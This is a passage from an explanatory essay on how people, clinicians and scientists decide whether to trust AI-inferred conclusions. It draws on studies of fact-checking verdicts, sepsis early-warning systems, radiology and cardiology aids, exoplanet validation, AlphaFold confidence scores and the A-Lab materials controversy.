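Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. About two thirds of the verdicts they used were correct, compared with half of those they saw. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one passage. Participants reported basing 68% of their decisions on the passages, more than on anything else they saw.

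One of the claims was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The model classified it as true with 73% certainty. But in one of the model's own evidence passages, a company that sells plastic-free tea bags said that not all tea bags contain plastic, so anyone who read that far could see that the verdict was wrong.

Every group could open the passages, so the study can't show whether they helped people succeed. It also used only eight claims, so the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose. For instance, they counted the model as correct for rejecting the claim that a windmill "could" wear out before generating as much energy as it took to build, but one passage said that a badly placed windmill might do that. A careful reader had reason to ask for more research, so people who did so when the model's verdict was counted as correct had not necessarily made a mistake.

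People may also open the passages less often in ordinary use than they did in the study. Participants were paid to assess the verdicts, and the passages were short and one click away. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants read the passages and paid little attention to the model, so the researchers changed the question and added the limit. People may judge a claim for themselves when they have good evidence in front of them.

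Reading the passages also did not stop people from relying on indirect signs of quality. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for clues to the sources' quality in the format and language. Some gave more credit to passages with statistics, although they could not tell where the numbers came from.

People also need to understand the evidence to check a conclusion this way. Comparing a verdict about tea bags with two paragraphs of English takes no special training. A leak detector could play the householder a recording of the hiss under her kitchen floor, but she may not know how the sound of escaping water differs from that of a boiler pump.

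### Does distrust lead people to check?

At the end of the experiment, participants rated ten statements about the system, such as whether it was competent and whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. People who trusted it more used its verdicts more often (r = .43) and reported using the passages less often (r = −.29). The second correlation is fairly weak, since trust accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported use of the passages.

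In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the study, Sun (2026) calls the trust ratings "subjective reliance". The correlation of −.29 is therefore between people's stated trust in the system and what they said about using evidence, and it does not measure how often they followed the verdicts.

Distrust may have led people to check. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But people may instead have lost trust because of what they found when they checked. They rated the system after seeing all eight verdicts, half of which were wrong, and those who read the passages had the best chance of noticing the errors. Another participant reported losing trust when a verdict contradicted the evidence. It's also possible that some people are more careful than others, and so check more and trust less.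 The same explanations could account for Ding and colleagues' finding that people gave lower ratings to answers they checked.

The direction matters when designing such a system. If distrust leads people to check the evidence, it mostly reaches those who are already suspicious, and people who trust the system too much never see it. If checking changes how much people trust the system, persuading them to open the evidence would correct misplaced trust. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' trust, letting only some of them open the passages, and then measuring trust again.

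The thesis also reports that people used 50% of the verdicts when they said they had relied on the passages, and 64% when they said they had not. The figures don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so the lower rate could mean that people rejected more of the wrong verdicts, or only that they had become more suspicious of all verdicts.

### What an explanation adds

Explanations made little difference to which verdicts people used. The gap in use between correct and incorrect verdicts was 37 to 39 percentage points in all three of Warren and colleagues' groups. People who received an explanation still rated it more helpful than the bare restatement, and reported using it in about 60% of their decisions.

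An explanation that supports the verdict even when the verdict is wrong is of little use to a reader until she compares it with something else. Some participants compared it with the passages and reported finding errors in the model's logic that way. But people with explanations were much less likely to open every passage, which suggests that many used the explanation as a substitute. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fluent explanations led people to accept wrong conclusions. They suggest that their own explanations did not have this effect because they pointed to specific parts of the evidence, but this remains a guess because no group had explanations without passages.

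Participants called some of the explanations of uncertainty confusing, with good reason. In the windmill case, the explanation quoted a sentence denying that a professor had said windmills "never generate" the energy invested in them, and gave it as a reason for the model to be more certain. It then quoted a fragment of the same sentence as a reason to be less certain.

A clear explanation may still misdescribe how the model reached its conclusion, so readers' approval is a poor guide to whether the explanation is accurate. Sun compared two ways of generating explanations of a model's uncertainty. People rated the explanations from one as more helpful, but those from the other better matched what changed the model's certainty.

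Li and Aral tested a more general explanation, a text from Google that describes how its AI search works and what its advantages and drawbacks are. On average, the text changed neither trust nor willingness to share, but it raised both among people who had never used generative AI. It could not help them tell true answers from false ones, because the same text would accompany both.

### How sure the machine sounds

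A system's confidence can vary from one answer to the next, so it could help people choose which conclusions to accept, but only if its more confident answers are more often correct. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Favoring the high-certainty verdicts didn't help them, because the researchers had made both kinds equally likely to be correct, much as Loconte and colleagues did with their lie detector.

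Li and Aral marked parts of some answers in colour to show how confident the AI was. Marking only the uncertain parts, in orange, lowered trust compared with unmarked answers. Marking the confident parts in green as well still lowered trust, but by less. Participants who saw the marks also investigated less, clicking on fewer links and spending less time on the answers than those who saw no marks.

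Most chatbots express confidence through their choice of words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They looked for a calibration gap, in which readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy less well than the model's internal confidence does. They also looked for a discrimination gap, in which readers are worse than the model at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

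In their second experiment, the researchers had the model write explanations in nine versions, combining low, medium or high confidence in the wording with three lengths. Readers' confidence changed with both the wording and the length. The wording can help readers judge whether an answer is right if it reflects the model's confidence, but length can help only if longer explanations accompany right answers more often.

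Steyvers and colleagues therefore examined whether matching the wording to the model's confidence would narrow the gaps. For example, an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.18 would begin with a clear expression of doubt. This is better than marking every answer as doubtful, but the wording can only be as reliable as the model's confidence. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the wording will mislead people.

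Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not reveal its internal confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the reply is just more generated text, and that models learn how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. It cites research in which models' stated confidence was systematically too high. Developers can correct this by comparing confidence with accuracy on questions whose answers they know, so a statement like "I'm fairly sure" also needs a record of how often such statements have been right.

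### A record of past answers

None of these experiments showed people a system's measured accuracy. Li and Aral came closest by displaying the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. They picked the percentages at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others. People trusted the answers with low percentages less. Even genuine ratings of this kind would include those from people who liked an answer without knowing whether it was true.

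Participants in Loconte and colleagues' study learned how accurate their lie detector was, but this had little effect on how closely they followed it. People also can't tell which answers are wrong from a single accuracy figure repeated beside every answer.

Showing accuracy separately for each topic can help people make better decisions. Suppose the museum replaces its chatbot with one that answers 500 questions about buildings, 90% of them correctly, and 500 about families, 40% of them correctly. A visitor who sees only the overall accuracy of 65% and accepts every answer will make 650 right decisions. If the museum shows her both figures, she can accept the answers about buildings, reject those about families, and make 750 right decisions. She could do better still by opening the links for the answers about families, since those are less reliable.

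## What do clinicians do when a machine warns before they can see anything wrong?

Clinicians mostly examine the patient, and if they find nothing wrong, they trust their own judgment over the machine's. But hospitals install early-warning systems to catch problems in the hours when there are still few signs to find. A doctor who insists on seeing signs that early will reject correct warnings along with false ones.

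### From vital signs to an alert

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, kills many hospital patients. Antibiotics and fluids work better when they start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors can easily miss sepsis because its early signs, such as a fast pulse, have many other causes.

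One of the most widely used warning systems in the United States comes from Epic, which makes software for patients' records. Its second version predicts sepsis from a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nurses' assessments. It uses a long series of small decision trees, built from the records of past patients with and without sepsis, and each tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied this version at four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted it using its own past patients. Every 15 minutes it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggered an alert.

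Researchers who check these alerts have no direct evidence of sepsis to compare them with. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the organs deteriorated by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if staff had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics. A correct warning would therefore count as a false alarm if nobody suspected an infection. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, that could also help it count as correct.

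### Waiting for something to see

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at a 285-bed hospital. None of them fully understood how it worked. Some assumed it checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They didn't think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

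The physicians cared much more about being able to examine the patient. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Physicians said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but they would follow their own judgment if they disagreed with the alert.

The developers had heard this from clinicians early on, so the version at this hospital alerted staff only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, when they had something to check. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped clinicians accept the system, and that clinicians might reject warnings that come too early to verify and then lose trust in the system.

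Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 sepsis alerts from TREWS, but only 53% within an hour. Users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they were not simply agreeing with TREWS.

It is hard to know how much the delay contributed, because the hospital also trained its staff, let them ask for changes, and replaced an alert that one physician called "irritating". Nobody compared the delayed alerts with ones sent sooner. The interviews covered 20 people at a single hospital, and the researchers' affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company that sells this kind of system.

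Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 users of CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. The users trusted it more when its prediction matched their own impression of the patient and less when it did not, although some treated it as one piece of information among many and did not mind disagreement. A clinician who judges a system this way will trust it less when it warns of a problem the clinician has not noticed, which is mainly when an early warning is useful.

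Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed clinicians in Brisbane for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* and found that doctors gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to a deterioration score. They therefore recommended that such systems avoid suggesting a diagnosis before somebody has examined the patient, because it might narrow the doctor's thinking. The larger of the two hospitals studied had about 150,000 alerts a year for 116,000 admissions, which also helps to explain why staff did not assume that every alert revealed a new problem.

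### What the wait costs

Suppose an early alert flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are developing sepsis. If doctors treat those 200 at once, 30 (15%) will die. If each hour of delay increases deaths by 4%, waiting three hours for a clear sign raises the total to about 34. Treating all 1,000 immediately would therefore save about four lives but give 800 people drugs they did not need.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the decision threshold, which in turn depends on how much harm the unnecessary drugs do. The 4% figure is also uncertain, because patients treated late may differ from the others in ways that affect their survival. But a doctor who withholds antibiotics after an alert may still have acted on it, by repeating a blood test or asking a nurse to check the patient every half hour. These steps make sense at a much lower probability of sepsis than treatment does.

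Wong and colleagues used 227,091 hospital encounters to measure how much time Epic's second model might offer. They set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from that figure and the false-alarm rates they reported.

| Health system | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Median lead over clinicians |
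|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 3.5 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 5 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 10 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 15 | 3.2 hours |

The weakest alert gave the longest warning, but Oregon's alerts gave more notice than Emory's and were right about as often, so these four results don't establish that earlier alerts are less certain. An alert's performance at one hospital may also be a poor guide to its performance at another, since alerts from the same product were about four times as informative at MetroHealth as at Michigan.

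The lead times apply only to patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Wong and colleagues assumed that clinicians recognised the problem when they first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Staff were receiving the alerts at the time and may have placed some of those orders in response, which would make the lead look shorter than it was.

A doctor may also want to know whether signs of sepsis will appear soon. When a score crossed the threshold, sepsis followed within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time, so staff would have to assess between 24 and 69 such scores to find one case. Many of these scores belonged to the same patients, so a hospital can reduce the number of checks by silencing repeat alerts for some hours. Even then, doctors would find nothing on most visits, and after enough of them they might well respond less quickly.

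### Were the patients better off?

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to patients when clinicians responded to TREWS, a sepsis warning system. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, which would be about one fewer death for every 30 patients.

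But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) points out that other differences between the patients could therefore explain part of the result. Doctors may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients also received better care in other ways, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. Adams and colleagues also compared prompt responses with slower ones, rather than hospitals with and without the system. Where TREWS issued alerts only after organ dysfunction appeared, clinicians could check the warnings, so the result can't show what would have happened if they had acted on earlier ones.

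Random assignment avoids the problem of doctors choosing. The 2026 review describes a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An early-warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, against 22.5). The pharmacist's involvement may explain some of the improvement. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. These figures cover only patients who had sepsis, so they leave out any unnecessary treatment that the alerts caused in other people.

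Trials like these are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies and found only three that measured what happened in practice, not just the model's accuracy.

The strongest result comes from a year-long trial of CONCERN, a system that monitors hospital patients for signs of deterioration. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned hospital units to use the system or continue as usual. Among about 61,000 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in the units with the system. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings. The trial's published plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had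 listed such transfers among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. Because mortality was lower, the extra transfers look more like early rescues than harm, but that interpretation was made after the results were known.

### When the machine repeats the doctor's suspicion

Epic's first sepsis model gave clinicians good reason to be sceptical. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had not treated sepsis in good time in only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged, so roughly one flagged stay in 38 offered a chance to correct a delay.

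Epic had claimed better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the company's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites later tests with results from 0.47 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

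The model's use of antibiotic orders as evidence was a particular problem, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from the existing suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Heavy workloads may explain some of that, but many of the ignored alerts contained little useful information.

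The second model did better than the first at all four health systems in the 2026 study. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the study counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. A doctor who learned to distrust sepsis alerts from the first model may be judging the second by an outdated record.

CONCERN is designed to pick up staff's suspicions. It looks for increases in how often nurses take vital signs and write comments, because they tend to do both more when they are worried about a patient. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely read what nurses write, although there is evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the patient's physiology changes. A doctor who has not spoken to the nurse may therefore learn from a red signal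 that the nurse has already noticed something.

A red score is much weaker evidence for the nurse herself. One nurse told Schwartz and colleagues that she could use a red score to support a request for treatment. But if her own notes had turned the score red, it would partly reflect her opinion, and a doctor who counted her worry and the score as independent evidence would be too confident.

### Experts who give the machine too little weight

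Radiologists make a related mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's history. The history made their judgments more accurate, but the AI's probabilities did not reliably do so, even though the AI could match many experts by itself.

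Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those Bayes' rule would give and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance to 31%. If the AI reports pneumonia because of the same shadow, she should stay near 31%. If it has detected something she can't see, she should raise her estimate much further. She can't tell which has happened from a bare probability. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to have one assist the other.

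Doctors can look at an X-ray again, but they cannot observe whether a patient's irregular heartbeat has lasted for more than a year. Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues (2024) tested cardiologists on this question in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*. The answer affects the choice of treatment, and patients often can't say when the problem began. The test used 44 patients for whom earlier heart recordings or a clear onset of symptoms had established the answer.

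| | First group of ten cardiologists | Second group of ten, shown the first group's results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the model | 64% | 60% |
| Correct with the model's answer | 72% | 68% |
| Answers that went against the model | 17% | 21% |

The cardiologists did better with the model's help, but they would have done better still by always following it, because it was right about 82% of the patients. The second group had seen how often their colleagues were wrong, but they were no more willing to defer to the model.

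The question had only two possible answers, so these averages also show whether the cardiologists overruled the model at the right times. The first group overruled it in about 17% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. For the second group, the figures were 21% and 20%. Both groups were therefore almost as likely to overrule the model when it was right as when it was wrong. The model was wrong about only eight patients, so a larger test might reveal some skill that this one missed. In this test, seeing which features influenced each prediction did not enable the cardiologists to pick out the errors.

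### A high score on a normal mammogram

Some programs now estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram on which a radiologist sees no tumour. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one of them, Clairity Breast, to estimate five-year risk from a routine screening mammogram. The company can market the score, but the authorisation does not establish what a doctor should do for a woman whose mammogram looks normal.

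A second look at the mammogram can't confirm such a score, but a more sensitive scan can help if a cancer is already present. *AI-based selection for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim et al., 2024) reports a Swedish trial that invited women with a normal mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned those who agreed to receive an MRI scan or not. The scans found about 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 16.5 in an earlier trial that chose women by breast density.

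These women agreed to be scanned because of a machine's inference, and the scan found no cancer in about 15 in 16 of them. The yield was still much higher than with the older method. But the trial's rules determined who was offered a scan, so the trial doesn't show how often doctors would order one if they could decide, or how many women would accept one outside a study.

The Swedish program also looked partly for cancers that radiologists had missed, which an MRI scan can confirm straight away. But a clear scan today does not show that a five-year forecast was wrong. The doctor and patient must then decide from the score alone whether to screen more often or consider preventive drugs. Even if MRI finds more cancers, they still would not know whether either step helps.

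### What stands in for symptoms

Clinicians most readily accept an early warning as a reason to check the patient, which takes little trust. They need more trust to act when they still can't see anything wrong. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to do so, clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later seeing the patient diagnosed with sepsis. They also relied on colleagues' recommendations, and one physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own. Danish psychologists interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) wanted continued evaluation data after a system came into use, and trusted it only with low-risk tasks such as screening patients before an interview.

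Personal experience is the least reliable of these substitutes. If 20% of alerts are correct, a doctor who dismisses 50 of them will see about ten of those patients develop sepsis, and she will probably remember those ten better than the other 40. Even if the alerts went off at random, about two of the 50 patients would develop sepsis on a ward where 4% of people do.

Acting on the alerts would teach her even less. If early antibiotics work, the patient may never develop the signs that would have confirmed the warning, so she can't tell which patients she rescued and which were never in danger. A randomised trial can estimate how many were rescued by comparing the group with similar patients whose doctors received no warning.

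## When do scientists count a machine-inferred result as a finding?

Scientists generally count a machine-inferred result as a finding once it has passed a check that could have shown it to be wrong, even if nobody has observed the thing itself. Geologists accept that the Earth has an inner core, for example, though nobody has seen it. The seismologist Inge Lehmann inferred it in 1936 from the paths of earthquake waves. In some fields, though, direct evidence can arrive a few days or years later, which affects what scientists do with a machine's conclusion in the meantime.

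### Seeing the middle of the sun

The line between observing and inferring moves as scientists come to trust their instruments. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), the philosopher Dudley Shapere asked why physicists said they could observe the centre of the sun. Light from the centre takes many thousands of years to escape, and it changes on the way. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with anything, so they reach the Earth in about eight minutes. The chemist Raymond Davis put a huge tank of cleaning fluid down a gold mine in South Dakota. A few neutrinos turned chlorine atoms in the fluid into radioactive argon, which he collected and counted.

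Shapere held that people observe something directly if information travels from it to a suitable receptor without interference. Scientists' knowledge at the time determines what counts as a suitable receptor or as interference. Davis's count relied on a great deal of physics, but most of it was so well established that physicists no longer treated it as a step in an argument about the sun.

Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted, and for some three decades physicists suspected an error in either his experiment or their model of the sun. The count was low because neutrinos change type on the way from the sun, and Davis's tank could detect only one type.

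In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), Ian Hacking gave a different reason for trusting an instrument. Small dense spots in blood platelets show up under an electron microscope and also under a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physical principles. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both instruments produced the same false spots in the same places. The same reasoning supports using a second leak detector whose errors are independent of the first's.

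In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen counted something as observable only if a person could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could travel there and see them, but a subatomic particle doesn't, even if it leaves a visible trail in a cloud chamber. Van Fraassen thought that scientists could accept and work with a theory about unobservable things while believing only that it was right about the observable ones.

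On his view, a planet orbiting another star is observable, but the position of an atom in a protein is not. In practice, nobody can visit the planet, while laboratories routinely measure the positions of atoms in proteins. When deciding whether to accept a machine's conclusion about either, it is more useful to ask what could check it and how soon.

### A dip in starlight

A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the star's light on every orbit. If the light dips by 1%, the object covers 1% of the star's disc, so it is about a tenth as wide as the star. Most repeating dips have other causes. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere tested a program on signals from the Kepler space telescope that astronomers had already classified. About 28,000 of the signals were not planets and roughly 2,300 were.

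In *ExoMiner* (2021), Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues built that program, a neural network that uses the same tests as human experts. Two stars that orbit each other can cause a repeating dip, but alternate dips may then differ in depth. A second, shallower dip between the main ones suggests the companion gives off its own light, although a very hot giant planet can have the same effect. If the centre of the light shifts sideways during the dip, a neighbouring star is probably responsible. ExoMiner takes in the data for each test separately and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

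The researchers counted a signal as a planet only if ExoMiner scored it above 0.99. Of the signals that astronomers had already classified, 1,727 passed, and only five of those were not planets. Of 1,922 Kepler signals that nobody had settled, ExoMiner scored 1,245 above 0.5 but only 368 above 0.99. The researchers excluded 47 of these that other teams had already validated and 20 that were weak, which left 301 new planets.

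Under the decision-threshold formula, a 99% cut-off makes sense if announcing a false planet is 99 times as bad as leaving out a real one. This cut-off missed about a quarter of the known planets. Astronomers can accept such a strict rule because a signal that falls short stays a candidate, and they can look at it again later.

The scores also make use of base-rate evidence. Valizadegan and colleagues combined ExoMiner's reading of each signal with a prior probability, which depended on such things as the type of star and its surroundings. Suppose ExoMiner gives a signal 0.90 and the prior probability of a planet is 0.95. The combined score is

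(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.855 / 0.860 ≈ 0.994

and the signal passes. In the test on classified signals, adding the priors raised the number above 0.99 from 1,507 to 1,727, and the number of mistakes only from four to five. Participants in the bus experiments resisted evidence of this kind, but here it puts nobody at risk of punishment.

If the 301 resemble the signals in the test, about one of them is not a planet. The 301 may be harder cases, since astronomers had not settled them. But planets are probably more common among them than in the training data, which would make the scores too low. The test also relied partly on inference, because earlier programs had identified many of the known planets in a similar way.

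### Validated planets and confirmed planets

Astronomers call the 301 planets validated, which means they have shown that the probability of a false positive is very low, usually below 1%. To confirm a planet, they would ideally measure its mass. Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* that astronomers work out the mass from changes in the star's velocity, which they measure from its spectrum. The velocity changes because the planet's gravity pulls the star back and forth.

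Detecting a planet from its star's motion is also an inference, since nobody sees the planet with either method, but the two methods are prone to different errors. The smallest stars are not much wider than Jupiter, so they can block about as much light as a giant planet, but they are around a hundred times as heavy. Measuring the object's mass can therefore show that it is a star and not a planet, which the dip in light would not reveal.

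Some statistically validated planets have later turned out not to be planets. *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars* (2017) reports that three of them are small stars, with between 9% and 16% of the sun's mass. *275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars in K2 Campaigns* (2018) put the number of recent reversals at six.

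More such cases came from the largest early batch of results. In *False positive probabilities for all Kepler Objects of Interest*, Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016) put the probability of a false positive below 1% for 1,935 signals, of which 1,284 were counted as new planets. *Characterization of low-mass companions to Kepler objects of interest observed with APOGEE-N* (2023) describes seven objects from that analysis that turned out to be stars. Morton and colleagues did not yet have the later, better measurements of the host stars and may have underestimated the stars' sizes, which would have made the objects passing in front of them seem too small by the same proportion.

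Seven errors would not discredit the method, because a limit of 1% allows up to 19 mistakes among 1,935 planets. It matters more whether the program's probabilities are accurate. When Valizadegan and colleagues tested the same program on signals that astronomers had already classified, it gave 2,409 of them a false-positive probability below 1%, but 446 of those, or 19%, were false positives. Morton and colleagues had kept most such cases off their list by also requiring every signal to pass separate tests.

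The NASA Exoplanet Archive, which many astronomers use to look up planets, accepts both kinds. Under its *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive*, an object qualifies if follow-up work and validation make a false positive unlikely and the details are in a peer-reviewed publication. If later research refutes a planet, the archive's staff reclassify it as a "False Positive Planet" and list it in *Targets Excluded from the Archive*.

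In 2026, Lafarga and colleagues used a newer program, RAVEN, to search 2.26 million stars and validate 118 planets, 31 of which nobody had detected before. RAVEN compares the planet explanation with each kind of false positive separately and uses the lowest resulting probability. A signal that closely resembles one kind of false positive therefore can't pass just because it looks unlike the others. More than 2,000 other signals had a high probability of being planets but remain candidates.

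An astronomer counting the small planets that orbit close to their stars can use a list in which 1% of the entries are wrong. But she would be wise to find out a planet's mass before spending several nights on a large telescope studying its atmosphere.

### Proteins on a scale of confidence

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of residues, the units that make it up. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around that residue would match an experimental one. Biologists can use these scores to decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

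In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with protein structures from X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Two crystals of the same protein can differ slightly, because proteins are flexible and may pack together in different ways. The last row of the table shows how much such pairs differ. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

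| AlphaFold's confidence in a residue | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| (Two crystals of the same protein) | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is useful because errors become larger and more common as confidence falls. But even at the highest confidence level, one residue in ten was misplaced by more than 2 Å, twice the rate for a pair of crystals. Only about 4% of the residues had scores below 80, so the figures for lower confidence are less certain. Across human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90.

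The researchers also compared AlphaFold's side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's main chain, with 102 detailed experimental maps. At least 7% of the side chains were clearly incompatible with the maps. The rate was the same for the 733 residues that biologists chose to discuss in their papers on these proteins.

An error of 1 Å often doesn't matter when comparing distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but it may matter when designing a drug to fit into a pocket in the protein. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the details by experiment. Read, Baker and colleagues also argue in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (2023) that experiments are still necessary. The error rates above are for the version before AlphaFold 3, which was released in 2024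 and added the ability to predict how proteins bind to small molecules.

The experiments now depend partly on AlphaFold. A crystal's X-ray pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the structure, and researchers often fill the gap by using a similar structure as a starting guess. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases where researchers used an AlphaFold prediction as the guess, including some where no known structure had worked. An experiment that starts from a prediction can still contradict it. Terwilliger and colleagues started their own maps from AlphaFold's predictions, and the X-ray data contradicted those predictions in places.

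### Were the new materials new?

A chemist who doubts a new material can measure the sample again. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray patterns of the products. Machine-learning models choose the recipes and infer from the patterns what each product contains. The original article reported that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

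Chemistry World reported in 2024 that critics had concluded the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The A-Lab had no experimental patterns for its targets, so it compared its products with patterns that computers had simulated from predicted structures. Those predictions put every atom in a regular position, but in many real compounds two elements share the same positions at random. The critics argued that a number of the "new" materials were probably known compounds of this kind.

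In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, had outside experts review the work, and found that the A-Lab had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases. The other four were inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%, instead of 71%.

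The machine's reading of the X-ray patterns therefore held up better than the researchers' description of its results. An X-ray pattern can help show what is in a powder, but not whether another chemist made the same compound in 1974. Checking that requires a literature search by someone who knows that a disordered compound may be described differently there.

### Forecasts that the storm will check

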